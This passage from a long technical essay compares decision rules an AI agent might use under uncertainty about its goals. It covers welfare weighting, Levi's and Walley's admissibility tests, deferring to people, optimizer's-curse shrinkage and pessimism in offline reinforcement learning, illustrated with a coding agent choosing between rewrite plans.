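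*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Gini training with a method that leaves a trained system unchanged and adjusts its action probabilities during use. In one setting, an agent harvested four crops that regrow at different speeds. The researchers used three standard training algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) and five seeds.

| Method | Total reward | Reward from worst crop |
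|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary training | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO, Gini training | 483 | 52 |
| PPO, adjusted during use | 804 | 0.03 |
| A2C, Gini training | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN, Gini training | 619 | 0.05 |

Gini training helped the worst crop with only one of the three algorithms, and it reduced the total reward by 31% in that case. The adjustment raised the total and made the harvest slightly more even, but left the worst crop at almost nothing. The choice of training algorithm mattered at least as much as the weights. The theory also has a gap, because the paper argues for scoring the average harvest, but training on the reward it derives maximizes the average score of individual runs. A system that harvests only wheat in half of its runs and only apples in the other half scores higher on the first measure than on the second.

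*LEMUR* (2026) uses Gini weights only to evaluate a system that learns from teachers with conflicting preferences. On a simulated cheetah, the system's best compromise scored 4886 ± 412 over five seeds, well above the comparison method's score. The paper leaves the choice of welfare function open as a normative question.

Work on language models has mostly used other ways to favour the worst-off. *APPA* (2026) compares averaging several groups' rewards, using only the lowest reward, and using an adaptive formula that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly. The formula takes the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, as the multiplier rule does, and reverts to a plain average once a fairness index reaches 0.99. *APPA* warns that training on the lowest reward alone can stall once the worst group improves. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for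 Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) found that adaptive weights served the worst group better than averaging did, and often gave a fairness index of 0.99.

*Projection Optimization* (2025) raises each objective's reward to a power p, takes a weighted average, and then takes the p-th root. Setting p = 1 gives the weighted average, and lower values give more influence to the objective with the lowest reward. The weights could be credences, leaving p as the only parameter for caution. The formula needs positive rewards, so a designer would have to choose an amount to add to Bold's −20, and the ranking of actions could depend on that amount.

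### More numbers to justify

Ordered weighted averaging has two free weights when there are three hypotheses and nineteen when there are twenty. In the coding agent's case, the second weight hardly matters. If the weight on the worst value is between 1/6 and 0.6, the rule chooses Middle however the designer divides the remaining weight between the other two values. The division can change the choice only when the weight on the worst value is between about 0.05 and 1/6, or between 0.6 and 2/3.

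Yager summarized a set of weights by a single number, its "orness", which is 0 for maximin, 0.5 for the plain average and 1 for the rule that looks only at the best value. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an orness of 0.35, as do the weights 0.65, 0 and 0.35 and the weights 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The second set scores Middle at 2.1 and the third scores it at 3.5. If Safe were worth 3, the agent would choose Safe with the second set and Middle with the third, so a designer who reports only the orness hasn't given enough information to determine the agent's choice.

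A transform r is easier to measure than α, even though it is a whole curve. If a company values a 50% chance of 10 at 2.5, then r(0.5) is 0.25, and a few more such valuations trace out the rest. The review of Buchak's book describes a theorem that a person's preferences determine r uniquely if they meet her conditions.

But those prices measure the company's attitude to known odds. The rule takes the credences as given. If the chooser thinks black and red are equally likely in the unknown urn, a $100 bet on either of Ellsberg's urns is worth $25 under the squared transform, so the rule can't produce the usual preference for the known urn. Laeven and Stadje combine a transform with an adversary who is penalized for changing the probabilities, which accounts for both Allais's bets and Ellsberg's urns. A designer who adopts their rule has to choose both the transform and the penalties.

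## Should the rule return a set of acceptable actions instead of one?

Every rule so far scores each action, and a designer has to justify the numbers behind the score. An agent with a set of priors could instead discard the actions that do badly under every prior in the set and return the rest, with no grounds for choosing among them.

Two well-known tests determine which actions to discard. The philosopher Isaac Levi developed E-admissibility in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974) and a 1980 book. It keeps an action if that action has the highest expected value under at least one prior in the set. Maximality, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed in 1991, keeps an action unless a single rival has a higher expected value under every prior in the set.

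In the coding agent's narrow set of priors, the credence in H3 is between 0.05 and 0.2, and H1 is twice as likely as H2. Bold is the best action when the credence in H3 is below about 0.13, and Middle is best above that, so both pass both tests. Safe fails both because Bold and Middle each beat it under every prior. If the upper limit rises to 0.25, Bold no longer beats Safe under every prior, but Middle still does, so Safe still fails.

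### A case where the tests disagree

The tests always give the same result when there are only two actions, but they can give different results when there are three. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and the credence in the first is anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Action f is worth 10 under the first hypothesis and 0 under the second, g is worth 0 under the first and 10 under the second, and h is worth 4 under both.

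The expected values of f and g always add up to 10, so the better of the two is worth at least 5. No prior makes h the best action, so h fails E-admissibility. But f is worth only 3 when the credence is 0.3, and g is worth only 3 when it is 0.7, so neither beats h under every prior and h passes maximality. Maximin over the priors picks h, because its lowest expected value is 4, while the lowest for f and g is 3.

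Suppose the agent can also toss a coin and take f on heads and g on tails. The toss has an expected value of 5 under either hypothesis, so it beats h under every prior. h then fails maximality too, and maximin picks the toss instead. No lottery over its rivals can beat an E-admissible action under every prior. Under the prior that makes the action best, no rival has a higher expected value, so no average of them does either.

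Walley thought it reasonable to assume that such lotteries are always available, in which case the two tests give the same results. Levi (1999) replied in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* that such lotteries are usually unavailable, and that if every mixture were always available, nobody could ever face a choice between just two options.

Levi objects to maximality mainly because it compares actions only in pairs. If the value of h rises from 4 to 6, h becomes the best action whenever the credence in the first hypothesis is between 0.4 and 0.6, so it passes E-admissibility. Maximality keeps h at either value, although at 4, whatever the right prior is, some other action is better. Levi illustrates this with two bets that win $55 or lose $45 on opposite events. Refusing both must be wrong, but it could be right if each bet won $45 or lost $55. Maximality permits refusing both in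 either case.

### How strict each test is

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes 2018, first published in a journal in 2007) compares these tests with a looser one called interval dominance, which removes an action only if another action's lowest expected value is above the first action's highest. Troffaes's example has six options whose payoffs depend on the toss of a coin with a chance of heads between 28% and 70%.

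| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | all three |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | all three |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | all three |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | maximality, interval dominance |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

Option 6 fails maximality because option 1 has a higher expected value under every prior being considered, though the difference is only 0.02 when heads has a 70% chance. Maximin picks option 5, but a lottery that takes option 2 with 20% probability and option 3 with 80% probability has a higher expected value, 2.40, whether the coin lands heads or tails.

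Troffaes proves that every E-admissible action is maximal and every maximal action passes interval dominance. The maximin choice is always maximal but need not be E-admissible. The choice with the highest best-case expected value, option 2 here, is always E-admissible.

That last result is a problem for a system that searches many actions for high scores, because neither of the stricter tests can remove the action that looks best under the most favourable prior, however overrated it is. Any protection has to come from what the system does with the actions that remain.

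But the tests have two advantages over maximin. As evidence narrows the set of priors, the list of acceptable actions can shrink but never grow, whereas maximin usually selects a single action even in complete ignorance. E-admissibility and maximality also depend only on the differences between actions under each hypothesis. If we add 26 to the value of every action under H3, the same actions pass, while the recommendations of maximin and the multiplier rule can change. The designer still has to put the hypotheses on a common scale, but doesn't have to decide what counts as zero under each.

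There are also precise grounds for choosing between the tests. For each test, *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) lists conditions that a person's choices meet exactly when the person follows that test. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (2022) starts instead from a limited record of someone's choices, which might suit a company that finds it easier to judge actions than to state probabilities.

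### Choosing among the survivors

The coding agent still has to choose between Bold and Middle. Levi suggests a second test, S-admissibility (the S stands for security), which selects the E-admissible action whose lowest expected value is highest. Middle's lowest expected value is 4.53 and Bold's is 2.93, so the agent takes Middle. For f, g and h, the test leaves f and g tied and still excludes h, although h has the higher minimum.

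Levi denies that this is pessimism, because the agent has already used all its beliefs to find the E-admissible actions. Its appeal to security therefore reflects its values, and a different agent could reasonably use another test. Walley would let the agent use maximin on the maximal actions. But the maximin choice is always maximal, so this gives the same result as using maximin from the start.

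Levi's two-step procedure produces choices that look inconsistent. An agent offered only f and h takes h, because both are E-admissible and h is more secure. It also takes h when offered g and h, but it takes f or g when offered all three. Levi accepts this because an agent with no single prior has no overall ranking for its choices to reveal.

Adding a security test to E-admissibility can cause trouble if an agent searches its options in batches. With E-admissibility alone, discarding the failures in each batch and then comparing what remains gives the same result as comparing everything at once. If the agent also applies the security test to each batch, h can beat f in one batch and g in the next, so the agent ends up with h even though it would have excluded h from the full list. The security test should run only once, after the agent has compared the remaining options for E-admissibility.

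The agent could also stay with the current plan unless something beats it under every prior. If the company currently only fixes reported bugs, both Bold and Middle beat that, so the rule requires a switch but doesn't determine which one to choose. If a full or partial rewrite is already under way, the agent continues with it, so the same evidence can lead to either plan, depending on which one somebody started.

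Picking at random is the least attractive option. An agent that flips a coin chooses Bold half the time, and if customers complain, it can defend the choice only by saying that nobody could have proved it wrong.

### Does the width of the set replace the parameter?

Neither test contains an α, ε or θ, so a designer might only have to choose the set of priors. If the lowest credence in H3 stays at 5% and the designer raises the highest, only Bold passes until the highest reaches about 13%. Bold and Middle pass between 13% and 65%, and all three actions pass above 65%, so widening the set never rules out Bold.

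Widening the set therefore makes the agent less decided, and it becomes more cautious only if it responds to indecision by asking someone, staying put or applying a cautious second test. Using maximin as the second test amounts to setting α to 1 for the actions that pass the first. The designer could use alpha-maxmin instead, and the agent would then switch from Bold to Middle at an α of 0.54, as it did when alpha-maxmin was the whole rule.

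The result also depends on the zero points. Adding 26 to every value under H3 still leaves Bold and Middle passing, but Bold now wins the security test because its lowest expected value is 8.13, compared with 6.68 for Middle.

The tests still show where the parameter matters. With this set of priors, the evidence is enough to reject Safe without assuming any attitude to caution. Only the choice between Bold and Middle depends on that attitude.

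### Acceptable steps that add up to a loss

An agent that may take any option that passes both tests can make itself worse off by switching plans. Suppose it plans to take Middle and switches to Bold, which passes. The next day it switches back, which lowers its payoff by 0.5. Middle still passes, because when H3 has a credence of 0.2, Middle less 0.5 is worth 4.03 and Bold is worth 2.93. The agent is now certain to be 0.5 worse off than if it had kept Middle, although each switch was permissible.

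Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) uses a similar case to argue that a rational person always has exact probabilities. Bet A loses $10 if it rains tomorrow and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Someone tells you about both in advance, offers you A, and then immediately offers you B. Taking both earns $5 whatever the weather. With an exact credence in rain, you would refuse A only if that credence were at least 60% and B only if it were at most 40%, so you would never refuse both. If your credence is instead the whole range from 10% to 80%, Levi's and Walley's tests allow you to refuse each bet when it is offered and earn nothing.

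Elga considers a possible solution in which people price bets at the midpoint of their probability range, here 45%. They would then take at least one of these bets. But they would also have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, even though they gave up exact probabilities because the evidence did not support such precision.

Levi had already answered a similar worry of Walley's. Someone who expects both offers should treat them as one decision, in which refusing both is worse than accepting both under every prior. Someone who doesn't expect the second offer is not at fault for refusing the first. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of choices and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Chandler shows that at least one imprecise model satisfies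 a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, though others do not.

Elga later withdrew part of the charge. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that maximin over priors passes his test if the chooser foresees both bets. She knows she would take B after taking A, which guarantees her $5, and refuse B after refusing A, so she takes A. She may still pay to avoid information, as the bettor with the three-colour urn does.

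Levi's reply seems good enough for a single agent that plans ahead and keeps a log. Before switching plans, the agent can check whether the switch would leave it worse off under every prior than an option it has already given up. But several copies of the agent working on the same program without a shared log could keep undoing each other's work, losing 0.5 each time.

### Asking instead of choosing

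When the surviving actions conflict, the agent could ask the company what it wants. Asking is an action, so the tests apply to it too. If the company knows which hypothesis is true and answers correctly, the agent would choose Bold under H1 or H2 and Safe under H3. Over the narrow set of priors, asking first is better than choosing Bold immediately by 1.1 to 4.4, and better than choosing Middle by 2.8 to 2.95, before subtracting any loss from asking.

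If the question costs the company less than 1.1, asking beats both alternatives under every prior and is the only action that passes. Between 1.1 and 2.8, asking and Bold both pass. From 2.8, Middle also passes. Above about 2.87, no prior makes asking the best action, so it fails E-admissibility. It still passes maximality until the cost reaches 2.95, when Middle beats it under every prior and only Bold and Middle pass. A designer can use this calculation without choosing a pessimism parameter, but has to measure the cost of people's time on the same scale as the value of a rewrite.

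Work on AI agents mostly bases deferral on a single probability estimate rather than a set. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule under which an agent hands a decision to an expert when its own expected loss is higher than the expert's plus the cost of consulting. It also describes a rule for clarifying questions, under which the agent picks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the user's intent and asks it if the information gain outweighs the interruption.

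The question with the highest expected information gain can be the wrong one to ask. With credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, asking whether the company mainly wants readable code has an expected gain of 0.88 bits, while asking whether it mainly wants to avoid changing anything its customers rely on has an expected gain of 0.47 bits. But Bold has the highest expected value whatever the answer about readability, so that question has no value to the agent. The answer about customers can change the agent's choice to Safe, which gives that question a value of 2.2.

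*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) proposes an agent that can act, escalate to a supervisor or abort. Its notion of admissibility seems to differ from Levi's. It gives escalation a fixed penalty and assumes that escalating eliminates the risk of catastrophe, which is true only if the supervisor notices what the agent missed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the idea as future work and gives the example of a system that should ask a network operator to confirm a route change when it is unsure the operator would approve.

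The closest match to Levi's and Walley's tests is in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025). An assistant learns a person's values from her choices, then recommends a change to the status quo. It can make the change, do nothing, or defer to her, in which case she either allows the change or switches the assistant off. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy preferences each, an assistant that kept only its best estimate of her values never deferred, while assistants that tracked their uncertainty did.

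Benavoli and colleagues give the person several utility functions that can conflict, and compare the assistant's options by maximality or by a version of E-admissibility. They prove that deferring to a fully rational person is never dominated. If she makes mistakes, whether an uncertain assistant should defer depends on the case, but deferring is always dominated for an assistant with no uncertainty.

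Their version of E-admissibility keeps an action if it is best under at least one utility function. If a designer applied it directly to the coding agent's three hypotheses, the agent would discard Middle, which Levi's test keeps, because Bold is best under H1 and H2 and Safe is best under H3. To match Levi's test, the list of functions has to include the expected value under every prior in the set.

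They also criticise the way companies collect preference data for language models. People usually have to say which of two outputs is better, and aren't allowed to answer that they can't compare them. Someone who cares about two things and weighs them a little differently each time will then sometimes reverse her answer, and an assistant will treat the reversals as mistakes. If it is also certain of its estimate of her values, it will never defer to her.

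Benavoli and colleagues would let people keep more than one option instead of choosing one. In a small demonstration, they simulated a person with two hidden utility functions and recovered how each function ranks the options from 100 of her choices. The method does not recover how much better one option is than another, so an agent that averages the functions under different priors would have to get that information elsewhere.

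## Does correcting for the optimizer's curse make deliberate pessimism unnecessary?

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied the disappointment that follows when someone picks the option with the highest estimate, and they proposed a correction that has no pessimism parameter. If the correction is complete, a designer who applies it has no reason to add α, ε or θ.

Suppose three options are all worth 0, and the errors in their estimates average zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the chooser expects 0.85 and gets 0. With thirty options the gap is about 2. The gap shrinks when the options' true values differ. In a 2007 correction to their simulation, Smith and Winkler report a gap of 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart.

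Suppose each of ten actions has a true value and an estimation error, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Each estimate is the sum of the two, so it has variance 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × 1.41 = 2.18. True values and errors contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of the highest estimate is error, and that action's true value averages 1.09.

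The agent has chosen well, because no other way of choosing from those ten estimates would average more than 1.09. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post with the same name as the paper, stresses that the fault lies in the forecast. But a faulty forecast can cause a bad choice when the agent compares its winner with something else. Suppose it could instead ask the company for instructions, which is worth a sure 1.5. If it takes its estimates at face value, it goes ahead whenever the winning estimate is above 1.5, although the action is worth more than 1.5 on average only when the estimate is above 3.

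### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about the true value and combine it with a prior. Let the prior for an action's true value v be normal with mean m and variance P, and let the estimate V equal v plus a normal error with variance E. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of v given V is proportional to

exp(−(v − m)²/2P) × exp(−(V − v)²/2E)

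This is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives (v − m)/P = (V − v)/E, and solving for v gives

posterior mean = m + r × (V − m), where r = P / (P + E)

The posterior variance is PE / (P + E). The factor r measures how reliable the estimate is. It is close to 1 when the error variance is small, which leaves the estimate almost unchanged, and close to 0 when the error variance is large, which moves the estimate nearly all the way to the prior mean.

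For the ten actions, r is one half, so a winning estimate of 2.18 becomes 1.09, and the disappointment disappears. Smith and Winkler explain that this works because the original estimates are unbiased for someone who knows the true values, but the chooser knows only the estimates. The posterior mean is the average true value across all the situations that could have produced those estimates. Picking a winner uses only the estimates, so it can't introduce a new bias.

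If every estimate is equally reliable and every action has the same prior, shrinkage lowers the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when reliability differs. For example, if the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, an estimate of 3 with error variance 3 has reliability r = 0.25 and shrinks to 0.75. An estimate of 2 with error variance 0.25 has r = 0.8 and shrinks to 1.6. The second action now ranks higher, without any added pessimism.

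The same can happen to the coding agent. Suppose its figures of 5.8 for Bold and 5.1 for Middle are estimates, with an error variance of 4 for Bold and 1 for Middle. If past changes to the program were worth 2 on average with a variance of 4, the correction shrinks Bold to 3.9 and Middle to 4.48.

A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a case where shrinkage does better than a mild penalty. Ten boxes of gold coins are each labeled with an estimate of their contents. One box is labeled 50, which is exact. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their estimates include noise equal to the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. These estimates are 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. The noise has a standard deviation of 8.2, so subtracting one standard deviation from the 60 leaves 51.8, which is still above 50, and the chooser takes a box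 with 45 coins.

A chooser who shrinks the estimates needs a prior, and can estimate one from the boxes. The nine noisy figures average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5. Noise alone would produce a variance of 66.5, which leaves about 5 for real differences between the boxes, so r is about 0.07. The 60 shrinks to 49.4, so the chooser takes the box with 50. Statisticians call this approach empirical Bayes, or hierarchical Bayes if they also put a prior on the unknown mean and variance.

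### Where a penalty goes further

If the noisy estimate is 8 instead of 3 and its error variance stays at 3, it shrinks to 2.0, which beats the reliable action's 1.6. An agent that ranks actions by a lower confidence bound, the posterior mean minus c posterior standard deviations, narrowly prefers the reliable action when c is 1.

| | Noisy action (estimate 8) | Reliable action (estimate 2) |
|---|---|---|
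| Posterior mean | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.87 | 0.45 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.13 | 1.15 |
| True value it has a 90% chance of exceeding | 0.89 | 1.03 |
| Regret it has a 10% chance of exceeding | 0.85 | 1.65 |

The agent's choice changes when c passes about 0.96. If the posterior is right, switching loses 0.4 on average, and the rejected action is better about two-thirds of the time.

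The last two rows show that the choice of action depends on what the caution is for. Someone who wants a value they can count on nine times in ten should take the reliable action. But someone who wants to avoid large regret, meaning falling far short of the best available action, should take the noisy one, because it might turn out to be much better.

### The argument for stopping at the posterior mean

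The true value an agent gets from its actions equals, on average, the posterior mean of the actions it picks, whatever rule it uses to pick them from its estimates. No rule can therefore do better on average than always picking the action with the highest posterior mean, and a penalty that changes a choice lowers the expected value of that choice by the difference between the two posterior means. This argument assumes that the prior matches the actual distribution of true values and that the error variances are correct.

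The correction also covers value hypotheses. Expected value over H1, H2 and H3 is a posterior mean, so it already corrects the overestimate of Bold that comes from relying on H1 alone. If the credences are right, an agent that uses ε or θ to choose Middle gives up 0.7 on average. *AISC team report*, from AI Safety Camp, makes the general claim that an agent with an ideal distribution of beliefs about its goals would avoid Goodhart's law as far as its knowledge allows, because it would anticipate any overestimate.

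In *Bayesian Regret Minimization in Offline Bandits*, Petrik, Tennenholtz and Ghavamzadeh (2023) compared the posterior mean with lower bounds in simulated offline bandits, where an agent must choose an action using only a record of past actions and rewards. They measured the regret that the agent's choice has a 10% chance of exceeding, given the data, and averaged it over 100 runs in problems with 5 to 100 actions. Choosing the action with the highest posterior mean did much better than a published lower-bound method. That method's caution parameter c grows with the number of features describing the actions, from about 7.6 for 5 features to 24 for 50, so its poor result is weak evidence against modest caution. But Petrik and colleagues also tried tuning c and found no value at which the lower bound did better than the posterior mean.

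Petrik and colleagues explain the result by noting that a penalty for uncertainty gives up the upside of uncertain actions. Their own method, which randomizes over actions to hedge against a large regret, did better still. So even with a correct posterior, an agent that cares about something other than the average may do better by not simply choosing the action with the highest mean. But if it cares about regret, subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is the wrong alternative. They agree that lower bounds suit an agent that wants a value it can rely on with high probability.

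Aouali, Brunel and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces*, also say that the choice between pessimism and the posterior mean depends on how performance is measured. They find the posterior mean the better guide when performance is averaged over problems drawn from the prior and over the data each problem might produce. They add that pessimism is better when the data are held fixed, but Petrik and colleagues found the opposite, so that part of the question is less settled than either paper suggests.

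In *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026), the same method chose actions with and without a penalty, and it did better on average without one. The penalty's size again came from a formula, which sets it at about 4 posterior standard deviations for five features and a 90% guarantee. *Valuing Winners* (2026) has a compatible finding for randomized experiments, that the best correction for an overestimated winner depends on whether the decision-maker wants an accurate forecast or low regret.

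Both bandit comparisons drew the true rewards from the same prior that the methods used. They confirm that a penalty worsens performance when the prior is right, but they don't test what happens when the prior is wrong.

### When the prior is wrong

*Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse*, a 2025 set of lecture slides, accepts that Smith and Winkler's solution removes the curse, but questions the source of the probability distributions and recommends looking for a good enough option instead of the best one.

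The choice of prior affects which action the agent picks. With a prior variance of 1, shrinkage led the agent to choose the estimate of 2 over the noisy estimate of 3, but with a prior variance above 5.25 it would choose the noisy 3. The agent would also choose the reliable 2 over the noisy 8, without any penalty, if the prior variance were below about 0.67, or if the prior variance were 1 and the prior mean were below about −0.73. A designer can therefore make the agent switch from the noisy 8 to the reliable 2 either by setting the penalty weight c to 1 or by assuming that actions rarely differ much in value.

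The two settings differ in whether anyone can check the correction. A company that runs thousands of experiments on its website can estimate from past results how much true effects vary. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025), at Meta, warn that Bayesian analysis is sensitive to the choice of prior, and arguably more so when the analyst looks only at winners. They therefore shrink each experiment's estimated effect by its own factor, based on that experiment's characteristics. In the longer version, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) report that this reduced bias more than existing methods did and gave more trustworthy confidence intervals, even when the data seriously violated the model's assumptions. Meta was evaluating its own method, and the results concern the accuracy of forecasts more than the quality of choices.

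The coding agent might have similar records of what past rewrites were worth to customers, but it has none for its credence in H3.

### Errors that go together

The formula for r also assumes that errors are independent. The curse is milder when actions share part of their error, because shared error doesn't affect which action has the highest estimate. If half of the error variance in the ten-action case is shared, the chosen action's true value rises to 1.26 on average and its estimate falls to 1.88. An agent that doesn't know this and halves every estimate forecasts 0.94 on average, which is too low.

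Errors shared by several estimates of the same action are more dangerous. Suppose four evaluators each give the noisy action an 8, each with error variance 3. If their errors are independent, the average has error variance 0.75, and the 8 shrinks only to 4.57. If all four make the same error, the other three evaluators add no information and the corrected estimate is still 2.0. This may happen with reward models trained on the same ratings.

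A prior that includes relationships between actions can also help. Aouali and colleagues use one in which related actions share hidden characteristics, so a recommender can learn about a film from data on similar films. If the prior treats actions as unrelated, an action with no data keeps its prior mean and variance.

### Errors with heavy tails

An estimate of 8 should have looked suspicious from the start. With a prior variance of 1 and an error variance of 3, estimates have a standard deviation of 2, so an estimate of 8 or higher should occur about once in 30,000 cases. The formula still shrinks an 8 by the same factor as a 3.

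Suppose instead that one estimate in a hundred comes from a broken measurement with an error variance of 100. An estimate of 3 still gives a posterior mean of 0.75, because the measurement is unlikely to be broken. For an estimate of 8, the probability that the measurement is broken rises to 81%, and the posterior mean falls to 0.44. The posterior mean is highest, at about 1.31, for estimates near 6, and it falls as estimates rise further. A comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites research by Denrell and Liu (2012) on this pattern, in which the top performers are not the most impressive because extreme performance is a sign of unreliability.

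With this error model, the agent rejects the noisy action without any penalty, and would do so even if only about one measurement in 1,600 were broken. This seems to support the Bayesian side, because the better model makes c unnecessary here. But the rare exceptions could instead be among the actions. If all the measurements are sound and one action in a hundred comes from a group whose true values have a variance of 100, an action estimated at 8 has an expected true value of 6.7.

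The agent's data may contain nothing that distinguishes the two cases. An unusually high score could mean that the agent has found an excellent plan or one whose value the proxy badly overestimates. The 0.44 and the 6.7 both come from exact applications of Bayes' rule, so the agent's choice rests on an assumption about rare events.

### Optimizing away from the data

*AISC team report* also gives the case against relying on Bayesian inference. The actions that look best usually lie where designers have little data about true value, so the agent depends heavily on its prior assumptions about how reliable the proxy is.

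*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an example in which one treatment can be set to any level between 0 and 1. The model of its effects is accurate and calibrated, the historical data come from random assignment, and the analysts split the data so that they don't evaluate a choice on the data used to make it. Yet the level that looks best achieves nothing, although the model predicts a gain that can be arbitrarily large. The model is accurate on average because it is accurate where the data are dense, but optimizing selects a level where they are sparse. The example is deliberately stylized, but the paper argues that ordinary regression with many variables behaves similarly.

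Mixing several hypotheses doesn't necessarily help. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that the average of several somewhat wrong objectives is itself somewhat wrong. Even if the true objective is included, a credence below one half doesn't guarantee it any protection, because an action may do well enough under the others to outweigh the worst possible result under the true one. Bold does something like this to H3. In a reply, a researcher whose proposal the essay criticizes says the danger is smaller if value is fragile, as in the earlier example of the 1,005 quantities. The essay's author agrees that extra assumptions of this kind are needed but is not sure which.

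### Does a lower bound protect against a wrong model?

The usual reason for adding a penalty after shrinkage is that the model may be wrong. But the agent calculates the penalty from the posterior standard deviation, which comes from the same model. When the four evaluators share a mistake and the agent believes their errors are independent, the noisy action has a posterior mean of 4.57 and a standard deviation of 0.65. Subtracting one standard deviation (c = 1) leaves 3.92, still above 1.15 for the reliable action. The agent would switch to the reliable action only if c were above 14. Shared errors make the agent both too optimistic and too sure of itself, so the penalty is too small in the case it is meant to guard against.

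A penalty is easier to defend if it has its own justification. Aouali and colleagues compare two confidence intervals for an action's reward. The first assumes that the true value was drawn from the agent's prior. The second allows the true value to be any fixed number, and its width includes an extra term. For a single unknown value, this term is the number of prior standard deviations between the truth and the prior mean. Adding it to c accounts for how far the truth might be from the prior mean. If that distance might be two prior standard deviations, a c of 1 becomes 3, and the noisy action then scores −0.60 and the reliable one 0.26.

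This makes c a measure of how wrong the prior could be, not of risk aversion. It doesn't help if the error model is wrong, because the interval still assumes normal errors with known variance. Someone also has to specify how far the truth might be from the prior, which for value hypotheses is about as hard as choosing the prior.

Researchers who train systems on a fixed record of past behaviour face the same choice. *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) describes a method that draws models from the posterior and needs no penalty, but its guarantee holds only on average over the prior, not in the worst case. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also drops the penalty, while *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) shifts the posterior towards models under which the system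 does worse. This last method still uses Bayesian averaging, but the shifted posterior is no longer the agent's best estimate, and the designer has to decide how far to shift it.

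## Does offline reinforcement learning show that pessimism is optimal?

In reinforcement learning, a system usually tries actions, sees what rewards they earn and adjusts. In offline reinforcement learning, also called batch learning, it has only a fixed record of what somebody else tried and cannot test anything itself. A program that learns from a hospital's records is in this position, because it would not be allowed to experiment on patients. Several theorists have proved that pessimism is optimal in this setting. If their proofs also covered uncertain objectives, a designer would have a reason for caution that does not depend on anyone's attitude to ambiguity.

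The simplest offline problem is a bandit, where the system makes a single choice. Suppose individual rewards vary with a standard deviation of 1, and the record shows an average of 0.60 over 10,000 trials of one action and 0.70 over 25 trials of another. The standard error of an average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trials, so it is 0.01 for the first action and 0.2 for the second. The lower confidence bound rule takes the action with the highest value of

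score = average reward − c × standard error

With c at zero, the rule is greedy and takes the 0.70. The scores are equal when 0.19c = 0.10, so the rule switches to the first action once c exceeds about 0.53. A common formula sets c so that the bounds for all the actions hold at once with a chosen probability:

c = √(2 ln(number of actions / chance of failure))

For two actions and a 5% chance of failure, c is about 2.7. The scores are then 0.57 and 0.16, so the first action is well ahead. But if we know nothing else about the two actions, the second is better with a probability of about 69%, and choosing the first instead loses 0.10 on average. Bayesian shrinkage might reverse the order without any c, but it needs a prior, and most of the theorems here don't assume one.

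### What the lower bound guarantees

Suppose every action's true value is within c standard errors of its average. Then the chosen action is worth at least its score, which is at least as high as the best action's score. The best action's score is at most 2c standard errors below its true value, so the loss (the shortfall from the best action) is at most 2c times the best action's standard error. In the example, this bound is 0.05 if the well-tried action is best and 1.09 if the other one is.

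*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) concludes more generally that the guarantee depends only on how far the rule underestimates the best action. Any other action with a decent reward and plenty of data can replace the best one in the guarantee. So even if the action with 25 trials is better, the loss is at most the true gap between the two actions plus 0.05. The greedy rule has no such guarantee, because overestimating any action can lead to a bad choice.

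Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, attribute the greedy rule's errors to what they call spurious correlation, which is the optimizer's curse made worse by uneven data. Suppose one action is worth 0.5 more than another, and the data contain 100 trials of the better action and one of the worse. The greedy rule picks the worse action 31% of the time, because one lucky trial can make it look better. The lower bound rule with c at 2.7 picks it 0.2% of the time.

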